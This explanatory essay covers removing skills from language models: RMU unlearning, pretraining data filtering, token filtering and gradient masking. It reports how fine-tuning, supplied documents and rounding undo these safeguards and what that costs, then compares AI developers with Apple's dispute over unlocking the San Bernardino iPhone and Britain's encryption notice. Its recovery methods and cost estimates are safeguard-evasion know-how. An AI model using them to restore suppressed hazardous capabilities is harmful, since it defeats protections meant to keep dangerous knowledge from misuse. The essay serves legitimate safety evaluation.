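When Proud and Fram applied RMU to all 36 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, its score on Perl problems fell slowly at first from 94%, then dropped from 46% to 11% in six training steps. A developer therefore has very few steps in which to stop at the right moment. They tried to stop in time in five further runs, but in three of them the model's Bash score fell too far before its Perl score had fallen far enough. They then added Bash to the retain data and ran five more, and the Bash score fell too far in all five.

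Editing a single layer did less damage to the model's other skills. In all five runs, the model lost more than half of its Perl performance without unacceptable damage to Python or Bash. But training on eight examples then restored at least half of what each model had lost. For example, a model that had dropped from solving 94% of the problems to 41% would return to at least 67%.

A competent Perl programmer could probably write eight examples in an afternoon. The result comes from one choice of layer, and larger models may behave differently. But Proud and Fram chose that layer with hindsight, which should have favoured the edit. A developer facing a real danger for the first time would not have that advantage.

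Factual knowledge sometimes came back without any training. After RMU edits to a late layer, models choosing from a list of candidates picked the correct ending for a sentence about geography only 47% to 60% of the time. When Proud and Fram asked about each candidate separately, with questions like "Is Ottawa the capital of Canada?", the models always gave the correct answer the highest probability of a "yes". These edits had already damaged other abilities more than the limits allowed, so strengthening them was unlikely to be acceptable.

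In another experiment, models trained to refuse geography questions refused all 159 test questions. A smaller model then suggested possible answers. When the right answer was among them, the refusing models picked it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because over the full set of questions the smaller model's most common suggestion was right slightly more often than the refusing models' choice. Still, a developer who tests only with direct questions is likely to overestimate how much a model has forgotten.

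Publishing the model can weaken the edit too. Developers usually train a model at higher numerical precision than they release it, and the rounding erases very small changes to the weights. In some early runs, the measured effect on Perl was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than in the model during training. Rounding also cancelled much of the gentlest retraining, but stronger retraining survived, so rounding offers no real protection.

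### Filtering the training data

Unlearning has to suppress a skill in weights that also serve many other purposes. Data filtering avoids this problem by keeping the relevant text out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

The researchers began with about 15,000 scientific papers on the subject. A language model picked out 6,178 technical terms from them that seldom appear elsewhere. A simple program then searched the more than 400 million documents in the training data for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained too few of the terms to need further checking and went straight into the training set. The rest went to a classifier, trained on some 198,000 labelled examples to tell a paper on the unwanted subject from, say, a news story about a vaccine. The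 whole process added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

In a stricter version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged. In one test, the list flagged 98% of the documents on the unwanted subject, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on that subject, so more than half of the discarded documents were harmless.

The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. On multiple-choice questions about the unwanted subject, chosen to make clever guessing harder, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the two main filtered models scored 34% and 35%. Random guessing would score 25%. When the models could not compare the options, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered ones scored between 24% and 27%. Filtering hardly changed the models' general knowledge. However,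 even the unfiltered model was not an expert on the subject, so the filtered models had fairly little knowledge to lose or regain.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the knowledge would come back by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of papers the filter had removed. The models improved but remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered model, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, which worked on the study with the UK's AI Security Institute.

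Circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's processing much as RMU does, did far worse. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia text soon restored the suppressed knowledge. Training the filtered models on the same text did not improve their scores on the unwanted subject. People often fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary purposes, so they could undo a weak safeguard without meaning to.

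### How big a budget the test used

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations in training as

6 × parameters × tokens

By this formula, the attempt to restore the knowledge took 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million operations, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. The original training took 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²², so the attempt used about 1/1,800 as much computing. O'Brien and colleagues put the actual figure for the original training higher, at 3.14 × 10²², mainly because they repeated some calculations to save memory. The attempt used about 1/2,500 of that.

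The attempt to restore the skill took 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours, while one original training run took about 15,600 chip-hours. If a chip cost $3 an hour to rent, the attempt would have cost about $100 and the original run about $47,000.

These figures describe the largest budget that O'Brien and colleagues tried. The models had not caught up when the test ended, so the figures do not give the cost of restoring the knowledge. Full recovery might take ten times as much training of the same kind, or a cleverer attacker might manage it with less. Computing is unlikely to be the main obstacle for models of this size, since even a hundred times the budget would cost only about $10,000. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps of training can probably run thousands.

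The right training text may be much harder to get. The datasets and test questions behind this experiment cost more than $200,000 to create. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data and get considerable expert help. Text on a truly dangerous subject would be even harder to find, and the attacker would need to know which of it was correct. These difficulties hinder an amateur much more than a government laboratory, which may already employ people who could write the documents.

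EleutherAI calls the result tamper-resistance, not tamper-robustness, because it expects that enough good data would eventually restore the knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that further training has already restored filtered models to full performance, in models that work on proteins instead of words. On later tests involving viruses, a recovered model did almost exactly as well as an unfiltered one. Larger models learned more from each training step but needed more data overall, because filtering had left them further behind.

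How hard it is to restore a skill depends on more than how much information the model is missing. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that rewriting the weights of a Deep Ignorance model in an equivalent form changed how much it learned from the same further training. A developer therefore can't tell how well a model resists tampering just from how thoroughly its training data was filtered, and has to test it against several kinds of attack.

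### Filtering single tokens

Filtering whole documents wastes harmless text and can miss stray sentences, such as a passing mention of salmonella in an article about growing lettuce in water. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. A classifier marks the tokens that deal with the unwanted subject. In one version, the model still sees these tokens but is not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker also replaces them in the input. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the unwanted subject, tried to preserve biology, and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

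Their most striking result is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine for the largest model, using the version with blank markers. They measured how well the filtered model predicted medical text, estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to match it, and divided the filtered model's training computing by that amount. A filtered model that took 7,000 hours to train would predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered one trained for one hour on the same machine. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold.

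This number measures how little medicine the model learned during its main training, not how much work it takes to teach it medicine afterwards. When Rathi and Radford retrained the models on medical text, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model treated with RMU did, and roughly nine times as many as a document-filtered model.

This is a useful improvement, but RMU is so easy to undo that 13 times as much retraining may still not be much. Larger models also needed less retraining relative to the compute used to train them, so restoring a skill in a very large model may take a smaller share of its original training compute than these experiments suggest.

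Token filtering also depends on accurate labels. Rathi and Radford deliberately added mistakes to theirs and found that even a small increase in the error rate made the filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by setting the classifier to remove more text, but this makes the model somewhat worse at everything else.

### Confining a skill to removable parts

Proud and Fram tried four ways of locating a piece of knowledge in a trained model before deleting it, and none clearly beat an untargeted edit. They think this is partly because ordinary training scatters related ideas across shared weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by controlling where the model stores the knowledge during training.

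Selective gradient masking reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. Training adjusts only the reserved weights on text labeled as that subject. It switches those weights off on text labeled as something else, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text with no clear label trains the whole model as usual. At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

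The main advantage over filtering is that missing labels do less harm. Once the reserved weights have learned the subject well, unlabelled text about it mostly adjusts those weights. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. The training data included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, but the rest of the model learned only as much from them as about one million tokens would normally teach.

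They also trained models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, removed biology in four ways, and measured how much further training each model needed to predict biology articles as well as an untreated model. About 137 million of the 3.7 billion tokens in the original training data (3.7%) were biology.

| How they removed biology | Biology text needed to restore it | Compared with the biology in the original data |
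|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 13 million tokens | 9% |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens | 62% |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens | 67% |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens | 67% |

RMU is presumably so much weaker because it leaves most of the knowledge in the weights. As the last column shows, restoring biology after RMU took less than a tenth as much biology text as the original data contained. After strict filtering or masking, it took about two thirds as much, so the model was largely learning the subject from scratch.

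Restoring the masked model took about 180 million tokens of text, half biology and half other subjects, or 5% of the amount used in the original training. Unlike the Deep Ignorance budget, this is the amount needed for full recovery, but only for a tiny model and only for predicting text. If the same share applied to the Deep Ignorance models, restoring them would take about 27 billion tokens, some 90 times what O'Brien and colleagues tested. The real share is probably smaller, because Rathi and Radford saw it shrink as models grew.

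Masking did no better than strict filtering in this test, and it made training about 6% less efficient. But it preserved more of the model's knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which the strict filter had removed along with biology.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combine filtering with active suppression. During the main training, they repeatedly adjust the weights to make the model worse at the unwanted subject, which in their tests was again medicine. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much retraining text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. If this holds for much larger models, restoring a removed skill could become considerably more expensive.

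### Supplying the missing knowledge

The effort needed to restore a skill matters less if the user can give the model the missing information, as the clerk could by pasting the bank's help page into the conversation. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. Without the summaries, the filtered models did little better than chance. With the relevant summary in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the summaries, but no combination of safeguards withstood retraining combined with a summary in the prompt.

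A search tool could also supply the text, and Shilov and colleagues expect masked models to have the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find something by searching, a person usually can too, so the model may add little. This is fairly reassuring for single facts, but less so for a project that involves finding fifty papers, understanding them and working out which ones contradict each other, because a capable model could save someone a lot of time.

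A prompt probably restores facts better than skills that take practice. The questions in this test were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary. Reading a good Perl manual would not make most people good Perl programmers, and putting one in the prompt may not be enough for a model that has never seen a Perl program.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers could make use of this weakness. EleutherAI suggests letting only trusted users connect a filtered model to a database of the missing knowledge. The company could then grant or withdraw the knowledge in minutes. Access to the knowledge would depend on permission, so the company would have to protect the database as carefully as a full model.

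### Skills that nobody taught

A model may also work out things that were not in its training documents. The Mythos-class models predicted how virus shells assemble using only their biological reasoning, without explicit training for the task. Anthropic tested them on unpublished results from a gene therapy company, so the models could not have remembered the answers. However, Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting.

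This does not show that a filtered model could do the same, because the Mythos-class models were presumably trained on a great deal of biology. But a filter aimed only at this task would probably have left in most of the general biology the models used. A much broader filter might have prevented the skill but also made the model less useful for developing gene therapies.

A model can learn some skills from the small amount of relevant text left in its training data after filtering. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents, a few of which contained bits of French. Researchers could still get some basic French out of it. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so a filter that misses one document in fifty might work well for a small model but poorly for a large one. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective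 as their models grew, but they warn that this trend could reverse in much larger models.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous skills can emerge in practice from data that has passed a filter. Until researchers know more, a developer has to test the finished model for the skill, not just check that the training data contains nothing about it.

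### Losing the skills next door

A broad filter is more likely to prevent a skill, but it also removes more useful knowledge. Even Rathi and Radford's token filter, which is unusually precise, made the model slightly worse at biology. Programming skills seem harder to separate, as Proud and Fram found when they damaged a model's ability to use Bash while trying to remove its ability to use Perl. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also questions whether filtering can separate skills as closely related as attacking computer systems and defending them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

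Filtering also does little about behaviour that needs no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed. These models were only slightly harder to retrain to obey harmful requests than unfiltered models, and some other attacks worked better on them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests.

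This is discouraging for the furniture company, because making payments overlaps so much with ordinary bookkeeping. Not giving the AI bookkeeper the bank password would be cheaper than filtering its training data and would probably work better.

### The developer's unedited copy

Restoring the skill takes this much work only for someone who has just the edited model. The developer may still have the original, because RMU needs an unchanged copy of it during training. Unless the developer deletes that copy afterwards, they can restore the skill by loading it, which might take minutes.

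Gradient masking produces versions of the model with and without the skill in a single training run, because the model is complete until the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Shilov and colleagues see this as a benefit, since a company could offer the full version to trusted users such as medical researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several removable modules, in models with up to 5 billion parameters. A company could then sell customers different combinations of skills from one model.

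A developer that filters its training data has no unfiltered model unless it trains one separately. Rathi and Radford think a developer could teach a filtered model the missing content fairly efficiently, while an attacker would still find it expensive. The developer already has the computers, the staff and the right text, which its own filter has separated from the rest of the data. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues decided not to publish the documents their filter had removed.

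So the developer may still have a skill that is missing from the public version, with only an access limit on its use. The owner of the furniture company could not get the payment skill restored by five o'clock, but the software firm might manage it if it had kept the full version. Anyone who deceived the firm's engineers, put enough pressure on its managers or stole the file might manage it too. They would not need the three weeks of retraining, during which somebody might have noticed a fraud.

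A developer that also wanted to stop itself from restoring the skill would have to delete the full model and the discarded text, and turn away customers with a good reason to want the skill. Even then, it could collect the text again and train a new model. For one of the Deep Ignorance models, the training alone took about five days on 128 chips. Training the largest models would take much longer and cost far more, though their developers are also best able to pay.

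Outsiders may not need to restore a removed skill if they can get a model that still has it. O'Brien and colleagues published their unfiltered model alongside the filtered ones so that other researchers could compare them, and anyone who wanted the biology knowledge the filtered ones lacked could download the unfiltered model. This added little risk, because more capable public models already existed. To keep a dangerous skill out of reach, every developer of a comparable open-weight model would have to remove it, because people could use any model that still had the skill instead of retraining one that didn't.

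## Apple's refusal to build a way into a locked iPhone

A company that has removed an ability may face an order to put it back. The Pentagon only threatened to compel Anthropic, but in February 2016 the US government got a court to order Apple to write software that would help the FBI open a locked iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI opened the phone another way before the court ruled on Apple's objections.

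### Why Apple could not read the phone

On 2 December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The next day, the FBI seized Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5c. The FBI had a warrant, and the county that employed him owned the phone and agreed to the search, but nobody could supply the passcode.

For years, Apple obeyed court orders to extract data from locked iPhones. That changed in 2014 with iOS 8, a version of its operating system that made the passcode part of the encryption. The phone combines the passcode with a secret number in its hardware to form the key that unscrambles the data. Apple has no copy of the passcode, and it can't guess the passcode faster by moving the data to a more powerful computer, because the secret number is designed to stay in the phone.

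The FBI could not safely try every passcode, because the iPhone's software makes users wait after several wrong guesses and can erase the data after ten. Ten guesses at a four-digit code have a one in a thousand chance of success. Without these limits, a computer making ten guesses a second would try all 10,000 codes in under 17 minutes.

The furniture company's administrator can restore the AI bookkeeper's access to payments by ticking a box. Apple had designed the iPhone with no such setting, even for its own use. But iPhones run only system software that carries Apple's electronic signature, so only Apple could replace the software that limited passcode guesses.

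The court order of 16 February, which the U.S. Department of Justice has published, required Apple to provide new software that would disable the automatic erasure, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically, and remove the extra delays between guesses. The software would not change the encryption, but it would make a short passcode easy to guess.

Apple's design prevented it from complying immediately, but did not prevent the government from demanding that it change the design. Apple had also changed how it described the limit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) points out that Apple first told customers it was "not technically feasible" to extract data from locked iPhones for a government warrant, and later that it "will not" do so.

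### Two to four weeks of work

Apple engineer Erik Neuenschwander estimated in a sworn declaration that designing, testing and installing the software would take six to ten engineers and other employees two to four weeks. According to Apple's motion, quoted in emptywheel's *Working Thread, Apple Response* (2016), the team would include operating-system engineers, a quality assurance engineer, a project manager and someone to write documents or tools. They would spend "a very substantial portion of their time" on it.

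That is at most 12 to 40 weeks of one person's work. If each person cost Apple $5,000 a week, the work would cost between $60,000 and $200,000. The government had offered to reimburse reasonable costs, and it noted that Apple had more than 100,000 employees. Neuenschwander replied in a second declaration, filed with the *Supplemental Declaration of Nicola T. Hanna* (2016), that only a limited number of those employees had the expertise and that the job would take them away from securing iPhones.

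Each phone after the first would take much less work. Neuenschwander thought adapting the finished software to another phone of the same model would probably take only minutes. Apple's motion, excerpted in *READ FULL-TEXT Apple Inc Motion To Vacate* (2016), noted that the Manhattan district attorney had 155 to 160 devices he wanted to open, and that officials in Sacramento had well over 100. If Apple spent 40 person-weeks on the software and used it on 260 phones of one model, the work would average about six hours per phone. The phones were surely of several models, so the average would be higher, but still far below the work required for the first.

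The government said the software would run only on Farook's phone, because Apple would build that phone's identification number into it. If thieves altered the number, Apple's signature would no longer be valid and other iPhones would reject the software. Neuenschwander answered that Apple makes one operating system for each model and adds the personalised signature during installation.

Both descriptions can be right. The signature would stop a thief who had only the software, but it wouldn't stop Apple or someone with enough access inside Apple. Once the software existed, Apple could open a second phone of that model almost as soon as a court ordered it to. Apple would then be limited by permission rather than by a lack of ability, and that limit would depend on judges turning down later requests.

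### The dispute in court

The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their work. In 1977, the Supreme Court considered three things before requiring a telephone company to help with an investigation: how far removed the company was from the matter, how heavy the burden would be, and whether its help was necessary.

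The government argued that Apple was closely connected to the case because it still controlled the phone's software, and that the burden of complying was small. It cited two cases from 1979 and 1980 in which appeals courts had upheld orders making telephone companies program their computers to trace calls. Apple (2016) replied that those companies already traced calls for their own purposes, and that in one case the programming took less than a minute. Apple also said that no court had made a company invent software to weaken its own product.

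Apple also argued that Congress had considered requiring this kind of help and decided against it, so a court should not use an old general law to require it. It added that an order to write code would violate its freedom of speech. The government argued that Congress's inaction did not settle whether a court could require the help, and that the order affected speech only incidentally.

On 29 February, in a separate case, federal judge James Orenstein in Brooklyn refused to order Apple to help open another iPhone. The ruling is listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*. Orenstein treated the All Writs Act as a "gap filler", not a general power to make companies assist the police. He also rejected the government's claim that Apple was merely worried about public relations. The U.S. Department of Justice applied again a week later in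 *The Government's Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Application* (2016).

The Brooklyn decision did not bind the California court, and the government complained that Orenstein had not mentioned the 1980 call-tracing case, which was binding there. But the California court had heard only from the government before issuing its order, so Apple might still change the judge's mind. On 21 March, the day before the hearing was due, the government told the court that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone, and on 28 March it reported that the FBI had the data. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016) then cancelled the original order and dismissed both sides' motions as moot. The case therefore produced no ruling on whether a court can compel a company to build a tool like this.

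### Had the FBI tried everything?

The government had told the court that it could not search the phone without Apple. The U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) found that this was accurate at the time, because the FBI had no method of its own, but that the FBI had not looked everywhere for a way into the phone.

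The unit responsible for extracting evidence from devices led the search for a way into the phone. A second unit in the same division specialised in breaking into computers, mostly for national security work. Its chief said that nobody asked for his help until a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before the court order. He believed that a long-standing policy kept his classified techniques out of criminal cases. After the meeting he contacted his vendors. One had completed almost 90% of a method for opening phones of this model and operating system but had put the work aside. The vendor prioritised the work at his request, offered a possible solution on 16 March and demonstrated it four days later.

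The chief of the first unit was unhappy because the case against Apple could no longer go forward. He acknowledged asking his colleague why he had brought in the vendor. A senior FBI official feared that the chief had kept quiet about a solution to win a favourable ruling. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone had hidden an existing method, but concluded that the first unit should have checked with the vendors before anyone told the court that Apple's help was necessary.

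The FBI disputed part of this account, saying that the vendor had developed the method by itself and that there had been no delay. The second unit's chief firmly contradicted this, and the testimony of two other managers supported him. Even in the FBI's version, the prosecutors did not know that a vendor was most of the way to a solution, although somebody in the bureau did.

The public report doesn't name the vendor or say what the FBI paid, so the payment can't be compared with Apple's estimate. The vendor came forward about five weeks after the managers' meeting, and Apple's engineers would have needed two to four weeks. Apple's refusal delayed the investigation only a little, but this was partly luck. If no vendor had been close to a solution, the FBI might have waited much longer, and the court would have had to decide.

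The vendor's success also weakens one of Apple's arguments. Apple feared that a tool for opening iPhones would escape its control, but the vendor's method, which worked on other phones of the same type, was never under Apple's control. Apple could at least have kept its own software at its headquarters. But Apple can try to find and fix a flaw that an outsider exploits, while a court order might require it to keep its own tool working.

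### The investigators' need and the next request

Farook had helped to murder 14 people, and the investigators had a serious reason to want the phone, because it might have shown whether anyone else was involved. Apple called this speculation and said that terrorists often use other encryption that Apple could not remove. But investigators can rarely know what a locked phone contains before they open it, which is why a warrant requires probable cause rather than proof. The government also pointed out that if criminals always took every precaution, wiretaps would be useless.

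Although this was a terrorism case, a delay of a few weeks was probably tolerable, because the government applied for the order 75 days after seizing the phone. Access would have been more urgent in the first hours after the attack, when the police might have been looking for an accomplice. But Apple's two-week minimum would have been too slow then, even if the company had started work at once.

Apple's prediction that more requests would follow was well founded, since the FBI's director, James Comey, told Congress he would "of course" return to the courts in future cases. Apple said repeated demands would require full-time staff in a new "hacking" department, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016). The government replied that a court should decide each case on its own facts, and that Apple already handled thousands of requests for data.

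It is less certain that criminals would have stolen the software. The government argued that Apple could protect one more program, since it already protected its source code and its electronic signature, which the government called "the keys to the kingdom". But more people handle a tool in daily use than one that employees use once under guard. Apple's case therefore depended more on how often courts would order it to use the software than on the risk from the first phone.

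The government suggested in a footnote that Apple could hand over its source code and signature, so that its programmers would not be forced to do the work. This would have let the government make and approve software for any iPhone, so it would have removed a much broader limit than the original order would have.

### Britain's order to keep an ability

Apple's encryption protected Farook's phone much better than his backups on iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple could read ordinary iCloud backups, and the FBI obtained the ones Farook had made up to October 2015. Apple later offered Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys for most iCloud data on the user's devices. With the feature on, Apple cannot read the protected data even if a court orders it to.

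Britain's Home Office objected to this kind of limit and gave Apple a secret order called a technical capability notice. According to Liberty (2026), such a notice can compel a company to change its services so that the government can use its investigatory powers. The Washington Post reported the notice in February 2025, and Apple withdrew the feature for new users in Britain that month, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Apple Appealing against UK 'Back Door' Order, Tribunal Confirms*. Apple repeated that it had never built a backdoor or master key and never would, The Record reported.

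British customers without Advanced Data Protection have ordinary backups, which Apple can open for a lawful request, so Apple could make their data accessible by withdrawing the feature instead of building a way in. Withdrawing a feature takes far less engineering than the software the FBI wanted, but it affects many more people. The American order concerned one dead man's phone, whereas the withdrawal denied protection to British customers whom nobody suspected of anything. The authorities still need legal approval to read a customer's data, but that requirement now protects the customer instead of Apple's inability to help.

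Court documents described the first British order as seeking access to the data of iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Senior American politicians objected, and President Trump likened the demand to something you hear about with China. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain has since limited its demand to UK users. Apple's first case ended in October 2025, and the company had brought a second by August 2026.

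On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, publicly confirmed that the British government had given Apple a notice, rejecting the government's claim that confirming this would damage national security. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, quotes a government spokesperson who said Apple had helped the police for years and the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The spokesperson compared this to a judge authorising the search of a home or a car, and said such decisions belonged to elected governments and independent judges, not company boardrooms.

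The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing on that question should take place in the first half of 2027. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the notice remains unpublished, and as of late November customers outside Britain could still turn the feature on. The secrecy makes the dispute harder to judge than the American one, in which each side had to answer the other's technical claims in public.

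### How far the comparison with AI goes

Apple lacked access to Farook's data, but its engineers knew how to write the software. The closest match in AI is a company that keeps a capable model behind a safeguard classifier, or one that has the full version of a model whose public version lacks some skill. A government could order either company to provide access to the model it already has. That would probably take less work than writing Apple's software, since the company might only have to change a setting or load a file.

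Unlike Farook's iPhone, a model that never learned a skill contains nothing to unlock. Farook's data was already complete behind the passcode, and the vendor needed only a flaw in the software that guarded it. Apple could also give the court a fairly narrow estimate of the work required because its engineers understood each step. A developer ordered to teach a model a missing skill may find it hard to predict how long the retraining will take or how well the result will work.

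The FBI also had no substitute for this phone, because another iPhone would not contain Farook's data. A government that wants an AI skill can usually switch suppliers, as the Pentagon did. If no other model has the skill, the developer is in much the same position as Apple, and a court may have to decide whether the government can make it do the work.

Repeated use would be an even bigger problem with AI. Apple's software would still have required the police to seize each phone and guess its passcode, but a developer that has restored a skill to a model can give any number of users access to that skill.

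The British notice suggests that a government could also act before a company removes an ability. An equivalent order would require an AI developer to keep a model that had the skill, perhaps only for the security services. The developer could still filter the training data for its public models, but it would hold a model that an impostor, a thief or a later government might obtain.
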